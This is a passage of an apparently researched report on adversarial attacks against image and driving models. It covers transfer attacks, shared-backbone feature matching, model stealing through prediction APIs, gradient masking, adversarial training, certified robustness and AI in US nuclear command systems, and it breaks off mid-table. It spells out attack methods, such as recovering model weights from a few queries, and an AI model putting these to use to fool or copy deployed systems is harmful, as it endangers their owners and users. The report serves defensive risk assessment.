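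Models with different names can belong to the same family. MobileNetV3 borrows elements from EfficientNet, and images crafted on the ordinary EfficientNet-B0 reduced MobileNetV3's accuracy from 73.1% to 5.4%, the lowest of any ordinary target.

### A patch that worked on another driving model

Sun, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Crash*, attacked models that drive a car from camera images. Unlike an image classifier, which gives one answer per picture, a driving model can make an error that affects what the camera sees next. In their scenario, the attacker's car drives in front of the target's car and displays patterns on a screen at the back. The aim is to draw the target's car onto a route the attacker has chosen.

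In the main test, the attacker had the driving model's parameters. A simulated attack counted as a success if the car came within a small distance of the attacker's destination, such as 6 metres, before a time limit. The attack succeeded on 34 of 39 routes for each of two driving models.

Sun and colleagues tested transfer by crafting the patterns on one version of a driving model called TCP and using them on two others. They measured success in two ways. Route compliance is the furthest distance the car travelled along the attacker's route, divided by that route's length. Steering compliance is the share of pattern changes after which the car's steering shifted in the intended direction. If the steering were equally likely to shift either way, steering compliance would be about 50% by chance.

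Sun and colleagues ran the test on four routes. The first target had 100% route compliance on all of them and 73% to 100% steering compliance. The second target, a version retrained for 15 passes through another set of driving data, had 71% to 76% steering compliance. Its route compliance was 100% on two routes, but 89% on the third and 79% on the fourth, which is lower than the 100% that Sun and colleagues describe the transferred patterns as achieving.

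The attacker never saw the driving model's outputs, but a camera on the attacker's car tracked how the other car moved, and the attacker used that movement to choose the next pattern. This was therefore not a pure zero-query attack. If one pattern turned the car too little, the attacker could follow it with a stronger one. An attacker who had to commit to a single pattern in advance could not have made this correction.

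The models also had similar designs. They used different components to plan the path and output actions, but all of them processed camera images with ResNet-34, a standard convolutional network. The transfer test included no target with a different image component, so it cannot show how much of the success came from sharing ResNet-34.

### Shared public components

Few developers train a large image model from scratch. They often start from a published network already trained on millions of pictures, called a pretrained component or backbone, then add their own final layers and retrain some or all of the result. The finished model may be secret, but an attacker can download the backbone.

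Suppose the secret model computes h(b(x)), where x is the image, b is the public component and h is the secret part. The attacker takes a picture z of something else and alters x until the public component gives the same result for both, so that b(x′) = b(z). The secret part then receives exactly the same numbers for the two images, and

h(b(x′)) = h(b(z))

whatever h is. The attacker has fooled the model without knowing anything about the part its owner kept secret, provided that the owner's model treats z differently from the original x.

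The budget rarely allows an exact match, and an approximate one may not be enough for every h. If the owner has retrained the public component b, it also no longer exactly matches the attacker's copy. But each of these obstacles is smaller than the one posed by an unrelated model. Two models that contain the same component with the same parameters represent images identically up to that point, unlike the separately trained networks that Gupta and colleagues tested.

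How much a secret model differs from an attacker's substitute therefore depends on how much the owner changed the model, rather than on how much the owner kept secret. In the driving test, the patterns worked less well on two of the four routes after retraining, which is consistent with this, but four routes are too few to show how much retraining an owner would need. The attacker also benefits when the two models share a design but not parameters, as the DenseNet and EfficientNet pairs show.

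Attacks can also transfer between models that connect images with text. Developers often train these models to represent a picture and its caption in similar ways internally, and Wang and colleagues think this helps attacks transfer from one model to another. One method they describe, VLATTACK, alters the picture and the text together and misleads models that were not used to craft the attack. Attacks transfer between language models too, especially when the models have similar designs and represent words in similar ways.

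### Why published rates can mislead

The most successful attack in a benchmark is the best of dozens, and researchers identify it from the targets' answers. A real attacker with no queries has to choose a method without seeing how any of them performs on the target. They can test methods on other models first, but the choice can still turn out badly. For example, OPS beat L2T in untargeted attacks on every ordinary target, yet L2T was more than three times as successful at producing a chosen label.

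Averages can also include the attacker's own models. Wang and colleagues report an average success rate of 66.8% across 13 models for the plain attack on four substitutes, but those 13 include the four substitutes, which the attack fooled more than 99% of the time. The average over the other nine is 52.2%.

Many published comparisons favour the newer method. Wang and colleagues found that several later attacks did no better than VMI-FGSM, which had an average success rate of 52.7% in their tests. Two of them, AI-FGTM and AdaMSI-FGM, averaged 36.3% and 39.9%. Researchers had apparently compared some new methods with weak or unsuitable alternatives. Some had also compared attacks that transform the image with attacks that only change the gradient calculation, even though an attacker can combine the two.

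Technical details also affect reported success rates. Some studies keep the altered images as numbers more precise than an image file can store, so the attack may weaken once someone saves the picture. Wang and colleagues recommend saving the images in a standard format before testing them. They also recommend testing against newer versions of the ResNet models, which are harder to fool because their training included more varied images. A high success rate against an old version may overstate the danger to a current one. Attacks that average many gradients also need more computing power, which papers do not always report.

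These problems mostly make attacks look stronger than they are, but others make them look weaker. A benchmark that uses only ordinary substitute models will underestimate the danger to adversarially trained targets, and one that tests a single method gives little evidence of what an attacker could do by combining several.

In both ImageNet benchmarks, the substitutes and targets also sort pictures into the same 1,000 classes and were trained largely on the same public photographs, so the attacker starts with a model built for exactly the right task. The published rates measure what a well-matched substitute can achieve. They are less reliable as a forecast for a target trained on private data with its own set of classes.

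### Choosing substitutes to estimate the risk

A defender who wants a forecast for one particular model has to decide which substitutes to test it with. Cox and Bunzel, who recommend both similar and dissimilar ones, measure similarity by centred kernel alignment (CKA). The tester gives both models the same set of inputs and records their internal activations. For each model, the tester then makes a table of how similar its activations are for every pair of inputs. CKA compares the two tables:

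CKA = HSIC(K, L) / √(HSIC(K, K) × HSIC(L, L))

K and L are the tables, and HSIC measures the statistical dependence between two sets of similarities. The result ranges from 0 to 1, and two models score high if they treat the same inputs as alike, even if their individual neurons have nothing in common.

The tester then forms two groups of substitutes, one with a CKA of at least r₁ and one with a CKA of at most r₂. Cox and Bunzel suggest values of about 0.55 and 0.35. The test should use at least three substitutes in total, preferably five or more. The tester attacks the target with images crafted on each substitute, then fits a regression to the results to estimate the risk.

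Similar substitutes are meant to reveal the weaknesses closest to the target's own, and dissimilar ones to cover regions that the similar ones miss. The method also uses an advantage the owner has over the attacker, who cannot see the target's activations and so cannot calculate its CKA with another model.

The suggested thresholds may be hard to meet. Cox and Bunzel cite earlier work in which most convolutional networks scored between 0.32 and 0.57 against one another, so each threshold leaves only a narrow band at the edge of the usual range. They suggest setting the thresholds by experiment for each application. For another measure, which compares models layer by layer and has a wider range, they propose thresholds of 0.7 and 0.45. Both ranges come from convolutional networks, so transformers may need different values.

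Similarity is also only a proxy for how much two models' errors overlap, and nobody can map that overlap completely. Cox and Bunzel support this point partly with a proof that a certain problem involving outliers in training data is computationally hard. That proof concerns poisoning more than evasion, so their stronger argument is the size of the space of possible inputs.

In *Defense That Attacks*, adversarially trained targets looked far safer when the attack images were crafted on ordinary substitutes than on adversarially trained ones, so a test that varies only the substitutes' design could miss most of the danger. A tester should therefore also include adversarially trained substitutes, whatever their CKA score, and craft images on them with several of the strongest current methods.

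Even a good regression would estimate only how the transfer rate varies with the substitute's similarity to the target. To estimate the risk, the owner also has to make an assumption about which models an attacker will have. If the target is built on a popular public component, it is safest to assume that the attacker has that component too.

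## What does keeping a model secret protect, and what must be protected in other ways?

Keeping a model's parameters secret gives its owner some protection, because the model is harder to attack without them. Before relying on that secrecy, the owner needs to know how long it is likely to last, how to replace the secret after a leak, and whether an attacker needs the parameters at all. Cryptographers have had a rule since the nineteenth century that a system should stay secure even if everything about it except the key is public.

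### Kerckhoffs's principle

Auguste Kerckhoffs set six requirements for a cipher in *La Cryptographie Militaire* (1883). *Kerckhoffs' Principle* (Petitcolas, 2023) lists them. The second, now known as Kerckhoffs's principle, is that the system must not depend on secrecy, so that its theft by the enemy causes no trouble. Claude Shannon later put this as "the enemy knows the system". The third requires, among other things, that correspondents can easily change their keys. The security of a modern cipher depends only on the key, and its designers treat everything else as public.

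The principle requires a system to stay secure if its design gets out, but it does not require anyone to publish the design. Petitcolas also draws from it the broader rule that a system should have few secrets and its owners should be able to replace them easily, because any secret is a point where security can fail.

Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, apply the principle to machine learning. They consider it unreasonable to assume that the workings of a defence will stay secret, even against black-box attackers. The defender may still keep a small amount of information secret if they can efficiently generate a new secret after a leak and if attackers cannot extract any information about the current one by querying the system. A fixed random vector added to every output fails the second condition, because an attacker can find it by subtracting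 the expected output from the observed one. Fresh randomness for each answer is acceptable.

A cryptographic key meets both conditions. A 128-bit key is one of about 3.4 × 10³⁸ equally likely numbers, and with a good cipher, decrypting with a key that has 127 of the 128 bits right still produces nonsense. If the key leaks, its owner can generate a new one at random, and knowing the old key doesn't help anyone find the new one.

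A model's parameters meet neither condition. Every answer depends on them, so every answer carries some information about them. The owner can retrain the model, but the new one learns the same task from the same data, and Gupta and colleagues' test of networks with different random starting points suggests that it will repeat many of the old mistakes. An attacker who stole last year's parameters therefore has a good substitute for this year's model.

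An approximate copy of a model also helps an attacker. In the earlier linear example, a substitute that matched the target's signs on 75% of inputs produced half the full shift in the score.

The 2020 paper *Block-wise Image Transformation with Secret Key for Adversarially Robust Defense* proposed a way to give a classifier something closer to a real key. The method for scrambling blocks of each image is public, but a secret key determines how it transforms an image before the image enters the model. The paper claims that nobody can extract the key from the model or the training data. However, it assumes that the attacker never sees the model's output for images processed with the correct key. Anyone who can query the finished system sees that output, so the claim does not cover the query attacks that a public service faces. The owner can change the key, but doing so requires a full training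 run, whereas changing a cipher's key takes almost no computation.

### What each secret is worth

An owner can try to hide six things about a model. For each one, the table gives the main attack that knowing it makes possible and what an attacker can do without knowing it.

| Secret | With it, the attacker can | Without it, the attacker can still |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | Calculate the gradient and craft inputs directly | Craft inputs on a substitute, or estimate the gradient from queries |
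| Design | Build a closer substitute, or solve for the exact parameters of some models | Choose a common design for the same kind of data |
| Training data | Train an accurate substitute with few or no queries | Use similar public data, or invented data and many more queries |
| Scores | Measure the gradient cheaply | Follow the decision boundary using labels |
| Defences | Adapt the attack to the defence | Try standard attacks and see which work |
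| Input format | Change what the model actually reads | Alter the object itself and hope that the change reaches the model |

Hiding a model's design is more effective at preventing an exact copy than at preventing attackers from fooling the model. *I Know What You Trained Last Summer* (2022), a survey of model theft, explains that calculating a model's parameters by solving equations requires knowing its architecture. Attackers can fool a model without that knowledge, and in experiments by Papernot and colleagues, knowing the exact design gave them only a limited advantage.

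The input format is a different kind of secret, because an attacker who doesn't know it has no ready replacement and may change something the model never reads, as with malware detectors. But a public service has to tell its customers what to send, so it can hide only how it processes the input, while a system with no outside users can hide more.

### How answers reveal a model

Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*, showed how quickly a service can give away a simple model. Logistic regression multiplies each input by a weight, adds a constant β, and converts the total into a probability:

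p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·x + β))

Anyone who sees p can undo the last step:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = w·x + β

The attacker chose x and can calculate the left side from the model's answer, so each query gives one linear equation in the unknown weights and constant. A model with d inputs has d weights and one constant, so d + 1 queries are enough to find them all.

Suppose a model has two inputs. The attacker sends (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1), and receives the probabilities 0.269, 0.731 and 0.182. The left side of the equation is then −1.0, 1.0 and −1.5. The first answer gives β = −1.0, the second gives a first weight of 2.0, and the third gives a second weight of −0.5, so the attacker now has all of the model's parameters.

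Like Papernot and colleagues, Tramèr and colleagues uploaded public datasets to commercial services. They then extracted the resulting models. They copied a digit classifier on Amazon's service in 70 seconds with 650 queries. Those queries would have cost about 33 cents at Google's minimum price at the time, $0.50 per 1,000. Copying a second Amazon model took 1,485 queries.

A decision tree's scores reveal its structure, even though they do not give equations of this kind. Inputs that follow the same path through the tree receive the same score, so the score can identify the path. The attacker changes the input and watches for a new score, which means the input took a different path. On BigML, another service, this method copied two trees, using 1,150 queries for one and 4,013 for the other. All four copies gave the same answer as the original on every input tested.

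Withholding scores slowed model theft but did not prevent it. When the services returned only labels, the researchers needed up to 100 times as many queries to copy a model, but for several types of model, the copies still agreed with the originals on more than 99% of possible inputs.

These were small, simple models. In *I Stolenly Swear That I Am Up to (No) Good*, Oliynyk, Mayer and colleagues (2025) reviewed experiments on stealing larger ones. They found 97 papers on copying a model's behaviour and analysed the 47 that attacked image classifiers by training a substitute. Most experiments used fewer than 50,000 queries. Attacks that used real images typically needed between 0.01 and 1 query per image in the target's training set. Attacks that used generated images often needed more than a million queries, or at least 100 per training image.

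The training data is a valuable secret when queries are expensive, although an attacker who has similar data can avoid most of the cost without the original files. How well an attacker can copy the model also depends on what the service returns. In the papers that Oliynyk and colleagues reviewed, probabilities led to better copies than labels did, and explanations led to better copies still. An explanation here is a map of the parts of an image that most influenced the answer. The service calculates it from the model's gradients, so an owner who adds such maps for transparency reveals some of the information that an attacker would otherwise have to estimate.

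Despite the number of papers, the evidence on modern models is thin. Of the 47 papers, 38 attacked models trained on CIFAR-10, only eight attacked models trained on the harder version with 100 classes, and none attacked an EfficientNet or a vision transformer. Twelve papers reported how often images crafted on the copy also fooled the original, but their results are not comparable because the largest change they allowed ranged from 0.01 to 0.9. Researchers have shown that queries can reveal a small image classifier's behaviour, but not that a stranger can make a good copy of a large modern one at an affordable cost.

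A model's secrets can also leak without anyone querying it. Oliynyk and colleagues mention attacks that measure a computer's power use, electromagnetic emissions or timing to discover a model's exact design or parameters. An employee or intruder could also copy the model file. The law offers little help afterwards, because it protects models as trade secrets, and that protection ends once the secret is out.

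### What hiding and hardening did to one digit classifier

A defender can also alter the model itself to hide or flatten its useful gradients, without removing the errors they point to. This is called gradient masking. Sometimes a defender does this by accident and believes that the model has become more robust.

The earlier linear model shows how this can happen. It gave an image a score of +0.5, and an attacker who knew the weights lowered the score to −0.284, which changed the label. Suppose the owner makes the model return +1 for any score above zero and −1 for any score below. Every image keeps its label, so the altered image still gets the wrong one. But a slightly brighter pixel no longer changes the output, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere and the fast gradient sign method has no direction to follow. An attacker can still craft the altered image on a substitute model that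 has a useful gradient.

Papernot and colleagues tested two defences against their substitute attack, starting with adversarial training. They tried it first on Google's service, which did not let them generate new adversarial examples at each step, so they added large batches infrequently. The resulting model misclassified 8.75% of unaltered digits and, after six rounds of substitute training, 100% of the adversarial ones.

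They then trained digit classifiers on their own computers, using new adversarial examples after every batch of training images. They attacked each classifier with the fast gradient sign method, using the classifier's own gradient for a direct attack and a substitute model's gradient for a transfer attack.

| ε in training | ε in the attack | Direct attack succeeded | Transfer attack succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
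| 0.15 | 0.3 | 10.12% | 38.54% |
| 0.15 | 0.4 | 43.29% | 71.25% |
| 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.91% | 1.31% |
| 0.3 | 0.4 | 29.56% | 10.30% |

An attacker who has the parameters can do everything an attacker without them can, including training a substitute, so the best attack with full knowledge must succeed at least as often as the best attack without it. But in the first row, the direct attack succeeded on only 10.12% of images, while the transfer attack succeeded on 38.54%. The target could still be made to misclassify images, but following its gradient no longer found the changes that did so. An owner who had tested only the direct attack would have thought the model was far safer than it was.

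Training at ε = 0.15 gave little protection against larger changes. At ε = 0.4, the transfer attack succeeded 71.25% of the time. In an earlier test at the same ε, an attack using a substitute with the target's design succeeded 75.74% of the time against an undefended local classifier. The comparison is rough because the two tests may have differed in other ways.

Training at ε = 0.3 cut the transfer attack's success rate to 1.31% at the same attack size, and the direct attack did no better. At ε = 0.4, the direct attack succeeded almost three times as often as the transfer attack, as is usual for the direct attack to do better when the gradient is informative. Papernot and colleagues concluded that robustness to very small changes amounts to gradient masking, but that robustness to larger changes can stop the black-box attack.

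The 1.31% still calls for caution because the researchers used the same single-step method to train the model and to attack it. Another digit classifier trained on single-step examples withstood the single-step attack of Bhagoji and colleagues but not their multi-step attack. *A Marauder's Map of Security and Privacy in Machine Learning* (2018) notes that adversarial training often produces gradient masking. It reports that examples crafted on a different model caused larger errors in one adversarially trained model than examples crafted on that model itself.

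The second defence was defensive distillation. The defender trains one network, then trains a second on the first network's probabilities instead of on the plain labels. During training, both networks divide their internal scores by a number T, called the temperature, before converting them into probabilities. The second network tends to learn larger scores to make up for this. After training, the defender sets T back to 1, and the differences between the scores become very large. If the right class led by 5 with T = 100, it now leads by about 500. The probability of the wrong class is then about e^−500, which a computer usually stores as zero, so the gradient also becomes zero.

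Papernot and colleagues trained distilled digit classifiers at temperatures of 5, 10 and 100. Distillation protected them against the direct attack, but the transfer attack succeeded at every temperature because the substitute model was undistilled and its gradients were still informative. Distillation had made the target's errors hard to find from its own gradients but had not removed them.

In these experiments, hiding the gradient stopped only the attacker with the most access, who relied on the target's own gradient. It did not hinder a black-box attacker, who never had that gradient. Training the model on inputs with large enough adversarial changes reduced the success of both attacks.

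### The case for secrecy

Secrecy still gives some protection. An attacker who has the parameters can test an input on an exact copy of the target and keep improving it until it works. An attacker who has only a substitute model must guess whether the input will also work on the target, and may decide that the odds are too low if there is only one chance to use it.

Secrecy also adds to other protections with little downside. Governments keep many of their own ciphers secret, even though the designers may well have intended them to stay secure if disclosed. This is consistent with Kerckhoffs's principle as long as the cipher's security does not depend on the secrecy.

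Fenaux, Srinivasa and Kerschbaum (2026), in *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning*, argue that openness can reduce security. They consider white-box attacks unrealistic against most real systems, because owners guard the parameters closely, and they expect query limits to stop most attacks that rely on the target's answers. That leaves transfer attacks, which need only one attempt. They asked whether knowing that a model has a defence helps an attacker who uses this method.

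Researchers ran nine attacks on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet photographs, using 181 models, 18 of them as substitutes. Only some of the models had defences against adversarial examples. The attacks could change each pixel value by at most 8/255 of its full range for CIFAR-10 and 4/255 for ImageNet. On average, attacks on defended targets worked best with a defended substitute, and attacks on ordinary targets worked best with an ordinary one.

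Fenaux and colleagues then treated the choice as a game. The defender uses a defended or an undefended model, and the attacker uses a defended or an undefended substitute. The attacker's payoff is the share of images that the target gets wrong. These are the payoffs for one attack, VNI-FGSM, on ImageNet:

| | Undefended target | Defended target |
|---|---|---|
| Undefended substitute | 58.16% | 30.01% |
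| Defended substitute | 34.84% | 36.41% |

If the defender must announce its choice first, the defended model is clearly better. The attacker responds with a defended substitute, and the target misclassifies 36.41% of the images.

A defender who keeps the choice secret can do slightly better by choosing at random. Suppose that the defender uses the undefended model with probability 0.2153. An attacker with an undefended substitute can then expect

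0.2153 × 58.16 + 0.7847 × 30.01 = 36.07%,

and an attacker with a defended one can expect

0.2153 × 34.84 + 0.7847 × 36.41 = 36.07%.

The attacker gains nothing by switching, and the defender has reduced the error rate by 0.34 percentage points. With transparency, the defender would lose this measured reduction.

Across the nine attacks and two datasets, transparency helped the attacker in 11 of 18 cases, by between 0.02 and 1.04 points, and made no difference in the other seven. A real attacker can also choose among the attacks. Transparency gave an attacker with that choice no advantage on CIFAR-10 and a 0.18-point advantage on ImageNet.

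The trade-off is real within the game but very small compared with the value of the defence. In the VNI-FGSM example, openly using a defended model instead of an undefended one lowers the error rate by 21.75 points, from 58.16% to 36.41%. Keeping the choice secret lowers it by another 0.34 points.

The advantage of secrecy also depends on small differences between averages. On ImageNet, an attack using a defended substitute did slightly worse against undefended targets (34.84%) than against defended ones (36.41%), which gives the defender a reason to use an undefended model some of the time. On CIFAR-10, the same attack scored 29.82% against undefended targets and 29.47% against defended ones, so the defender should always use the defended model and secrecy gives no advantage. The defended and undefended groups contained different numbers of models and different designs, so another selection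 could easily change which case applies.

In this game, the defender needs to hide only which model is in use at the moment. An attacker who knows that the defender uses the undefended model 21.53% of the time still gets 36.07% with either substitute, so the defender loses nothing by publishing that policy. The transparent version of the game lets the defender announce only a definite choice, not odds. The secret is a random draw, which the defender can repeat at any time. This makes it much more like a cryptographic key than a secret design, so the result fits Kerckhoffs's principle better than it first appears to.

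A random choice of model can leak like other secrets, because an attacker who can query the system may be able to tell from its answers which model is running. Random choice also means that the owner sometimes relies on an undefended model. That may be acceptable when performance is averaged over thousands of photographs, but not when a single error would be a disaster.

The study measures what happens when an attacker learns whether a model has a defence, but not which defence it is, how the owner trained the model or what its parameters are. Fenaux and colleagues reasonably suggest that if even this can help an attacker, fuller disclosure may help more, but their results don't show how much more. The results also cover only untargeted attacks on image classifiers.

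### Defences that still work after disclosure

Adversarial training, if done well, reduces the errors themselves. In its general form, the defender looks for the parameters θ that minimise

average over (x, y) of max J(θ, x + δ, y),

where the maximum covers every change δ within the budget ε. Each training step therefore contains an attack. The algorithm first alters the images to make the current model's error as large as possible, then adjusts θ to reduce the error on the altered images. If the attack takes ten gradient steps, training needs roughly eleven times as much computing as usual.

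The linear example shows why the result does not depend on secrecy. Changing every input by ε can lower the score by at most ε times the total size of the weights. With 784 weights of size 0.01, the total is 7.84, so at ε = 0.1 the attacker can lower the score by 0.784. Suppose training instead produces a model that relies on fewer, more reliable inputs. The image still scores +0.5, but the total size of the weights is only 3. The attacker can now lower the score by at most 0.3, so the image keeps a score of at least +0.2 and its correct label, even if the owner publishes every weight.

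The drawback is that the model stops using inputs that were useful on ordinary images. Given Ilyas and colleagues' account of fragile but predictive patterns, we should expect the same of deep networks. Fenaux and colleagues' results show the size of the drawback, and of the benefit, for a large set of published models. The defended models use several kinds of defence and came from RobustBench, a public collection that ranks models by their resistance to attack. The last column gives the average result of the most successful transfer attack on each group.

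| Images and budget | Models | Errors on unaltered images | Errors under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 12 undefended | 6.0% | 98.4% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 66 defended | 12.3% | 29.5% |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | 68 undefended | 24.2% | 71.1% |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | 17 defended | 28.3% | 36.5% |

On CIFAR-10, the defended models made twice as many mistakes as undefended ones on ordinary images, but less than a third as many under attack. If all mistakes matter equally, a defended model is the better choice only when attackers have altered more than about 8% of its inputs, or about 11% for ImageNet. In most systems, the share is far lower. But an attacker can choose the moment when an error does the most harm, so mistakes rarely matter equally.

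The errors under attack come from transferred images, which were made to fool a different model. An attacker with the parameters could cause at least as many errors, and probably many more. These defences still reduce errors when the attacker knows everything, but a defended model is safer with secret parameters than with public ones.

Adversarial training also gives no guarantee, because it trains the model on the worst input changes it can find, and a better attack may find worse ones. Certified robustness replaces this search with a proof that no change within a set size limit can alter the model's answer for a given input.

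For a linear model, the proof takes one line. The score cannot change sign unless ε times the total weight is at least as large as the score. So an image that scores +0.5 is safe on the original model for any ε below 0.5 / 7.84 = 0.064, and on the hardened model for any ε below 0.5 / 3 = 0.167. A deep network has many layers of such sums with non-linear steps between them, and checking every possible change soon takes too much computation.

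Randomised smoothing avoids checking the network's interior. The owner makes many copies of the input, adds different random noise to each, classifies all of them, and returns the most common label. A small change to the original image moves this whole cloud of noisy copies only slightly, so most of the votes stay the same. If the noise has a standard deviation of σ and the winning label has a probability p of more than one half, no change with a Euclidean length below

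R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

can alter the result. Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve. With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.99, Φ⁻¹(p) is 2.326 and R is 1.16.

This guarantee holds even if the attacker knows the model, the noise level and the method. But for large images, the change it covers in each component can be very small. If an attacker spreads the change evenly over n components, a length of 1.16 allows a change of 1.16/√n in each. That is 0.04 for the 784 pixels of a digit, but 0.003 for the 150,528 values of a colour photograph, which is less than one brightness step in an ordinary image file. More noise would increase R, but the model would then have to recognise pictures almost hidden by the noise.

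The owner also has to estimate p with high confidence, which takes many copies. With 1,000 copies, every answer needs 1,000 times as much computing. Fenaux and colleagues describe provable defences as often impractical because of the computing they need. A certificate also guarantees only that the model's answer will stay the same within the budget, even if that answer was wrong for the original image.

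### Testing against an attacker who knows the defence

Most defences come without a proof that they work, so their owners have to rely on tests, which have a poor record. Carlini and colleagues reported in 2019 that other researchers soon found most published defences to be ineffective. They warn that running existing attacks at their default settings is not enough. Those attacks were built to beat earlier defences, so one that fails against a new defence may only need adjusting.

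Testing a defence requires an adaptive attack, one designed specifically to defeat it. The tester starts from a full description of the defence, works out why existing attacks fail, and changes them accordingly. If a defence flattens the gradient, the tester can use a different measure of error that still has a slope, attack using only the target's labels, or try adversarial images made against another model. In Feng and colleagues' tests, the query detector Blacklight stopped every standard attack but not the adapted ones.

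A test in which the attacker does not know that a defence exists provides almost no evidence that the defence is secure. In 2017, Carlini and Wagner used such a test only to show that some defences failed even when the attacker did not know about them. According to Carlini and colleagues, the two later regretted not making this purpose explicit, and they discourage others from citing their work to justify such tests.

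Random testing cannot replace an adaptive attack either. If a system fails on one input in a billion, a million random trials have just under a 0.1% chance of finding a failure, so the system will almost certainly pass them all. An attacker chooses inputs deliberately and may find a failure quickly.

A thorough test that assumes the attacker has full knowledge of the model also covers attackers who know less. If the best white-box attack fails, a black-box attack within the same budget should fail too, because the white-box attacker could have used it. But a model that resists every black-box attack in a test may fail as soon as its parameters leak. An owner who wants to depend on a defence should therefore test it as if the secrets were already public, and treat any remaining secrecy as extra protection.

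Defences against model theft have not yet reached this standard. Oliynyk and colleagues call for general guidelines for evaluating them, like those that already exist for adversarial examples.

Every test also depends on its assumptions about what the attacker can change. Researchers usually limit the change to each pixel because this makes the test precise. Carlini and colleagues think a model that fails this test will almost certainly fail against realistic attackers too. Passing it proves much less, because a model that withstands every small change to its pixels may still fail when someone rotates an object or covers part of it with a sticker. Before testing a defence, the owner has to work out which parts of the input an attacker could change.

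## What would an attacker know about the inputs of a military or nuclear system?

In most published experiments, the attacker can set every number the model receives. A military system gets its numbers from satellites, radars, cameras and radio receivers, so an outsider can usually change only what those sensors observe. The outsider may not know which sensors feed the model or how the system processes their data.

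A wrong answer could do the most harm where nuclear weapons are involved. Nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) is the set of systems a state uses to detect an attack, decide how to respond and send orders to its nuclear forces. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence, and Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications* (2025), which summarises a workshop of 30 specialists, counts more than 200 programmes in the US network.

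### Where the United States uses AI around nuclear weapons

Some of the AI in these systems follows rules that programmers wrote, and some has learned from data, like the image classifiers in the earlier experiments. The evidence on gradients, substitutes and transfer concerns trained models, though an enemy can also deceive a rule-based system, for example with a decoy. Public accounts of NC3 often leave out which kind a system uses.

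According to the Federation of American Scientists, the United States already uses AI for early warning and signals processing. At least some of this is rule-based software that combines data from several command centres. The Federation thinks the United States is probably exploring machine learning as well, but says it is unclear whether the country is considering generative AI, the kind that writes text or makes pictures.

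Mishra and Reiner (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Command, Control & Communications*, give a similar account of missile warning. The software applies rules to sensor data to identify a launch and its trajectory, then passes the result to human operators to validate. They also describe Pathfinder, a system at NORAD, the US-Canadian command that watches for air and missile attacks. Pathfinder combines data from more than 300 military, commercial and government sensors.

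Planners have traditionally preferred deterministic systems, which always give the same output for the same input. Determinism alone does not protect a system from adversarial examples, because a trained classifier with fixed parameters is normally deterministic too. The more useful difference between written rules and a trained classifier is that engineers can read and check the rules.

| Function | Described as in use | Proposed or under development |
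|---|---|---|
| Early warning | Rule-based detection and tracking, Pathfinder | Trained filters for false missile tracks, comparison with the heat signatures of known missiles, detection of faulty sensors |
| Intelligence imagery | Computer vision that monitors mobile launchers and submarines | Joint analysis of satellite, radar and other intelligence data |
| Communications | No named system | Cybersecurity, checks on the identity of senders, operation when links fail |
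| Maintenance | Prediction of equipment failures | Wider use in logistics |
| Decision support | No named system | Analysis of an adversary's behaviour, support for leaders in a crisis |

The evidence for current use is uneven. Pathfinder is a named system, but Mishra and Reiner name no system that monitors launchers or predicts equipment failures. They also mix present and possible uses, writing that language-analysis tools "could be and often are applied" to communications.

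*Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026) describes two development projects. In 2024, the defence company Northrop Grumman was developing machine-learning software to help the US Space Force filter out false missile tracks. The software estimates how likely it is that an object is a missile from features such as its shape, how high it is and how fast it is moving. In September 2026, the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit announced plans for technology that would combine satellite, radar and other intelligence data and find connections that analysts might miss.

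AI adoption in core nuclear systems appears to be slow. Workshop participants told the Federation of American Scientists that much of the US network is too old to run modern AI. In *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI*, Scharre and Depp (2026) describe nuclear uses as "taking a back seat" at the Department of Defense. Work continues on AI for the cybersecurity of nuclear command, control and communications (NC3), but the department is concentrating on planning, intelligence analysis, operations and office work.

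Decision support is the most disputed proposal. Some workshop participants thought AI could give leaders more time to decide, while others feared it would push them to decide faster. US Strategic Command, which is responsible for the country's nuclear forces, said in 2025 that it would use AI to speed up human decisions but keep a person "in the loop" for all actions critical to a presidential decision on nuclear use. In the same statement, which Mishra and Reiner quote, the command described bridging a gap towards adopting machine learning in nuclear systems, so it evidently did not consider that adoption complete.

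Nearly all of this evidence concerns the United States. Much less is public about how China and other nuclear-armed states use AI in these systems.

### Peripheral and shared systems

If states are slow to add machine learning to core NC3 computers, trained models are likely to appear first in the systems around them. In *Autonomy and machine learning at the interface of nuclear weapons*, Avin and Amadae (2019) argue that attackers may find an opening in these peripheral systems, which get less attention than the core. They write that awareness of the threat has greatly improved the security of the core computers and made states somewhat reluctant to put machine learning into them. Their examples of peripheral systems include satellites that relay communications and images, simulators for planning and testing strategies, and even the networks that bring news to officials.

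"Entangled" systems, which serve both nuclear and conventional forces, are a particular concern. States often don't think of these systems as nuclear, so they examine their security less closely. An attacker may make the same mistake and intend a limited attack on a conventional system, while the target state may see an attack on its nuclear deterrent.

Such sharing is common. SIPRI, a peace-research institute in Stockholm, gives examples in *Impact of Military Artificial Intelligence on Nuclear Escalation Risk* (2025). US early-warning satellites detect both nuclear and non-nuclear attacks, and Russia's Iskander system launches missiles that can carry either kind of warhead. Conventional command systems also increasingly depend on outside suppliers. RAND's *How might future C2 and counter-C2 systems affect strategic stability?* lists commercial cloud services, satellites, communications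 networks and undersea cables among the services that now support critical functions but that the armed forces don't directly control.

Avin and Amadae make an argument about scrutiny, but they did not test it by comparing security reviews of core and peripheral systems. Much of the information needed for that comparison is secret. Their prediction about where machine learning would appear does fit Scharre and Depp's 2026 account, in which the Pentagon concentrates on intelligence analysis and planning.

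They also admit that it is hard to describe how a compromised peripheral system could lead to an unauthorised launch. An attack could do serious damage without causing a launch. If a trained model misreads satellite images, its error may enter the assessment that leaders receive, even though the model does not control a weapon.

### How the attacker's position differs from the laboratory

None of the studies discussed here tested an adversarial attack on a real nuclear system. Governments may have run such tests in secret. Anyone estimating the danger from public evidence has to start from laboratory attacks and allow for the differences between laboratory conditions and a real nuclear system.

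| | Papernot and colleagues' attacker | An outsider facing a military sensor system |
|---|---|---|
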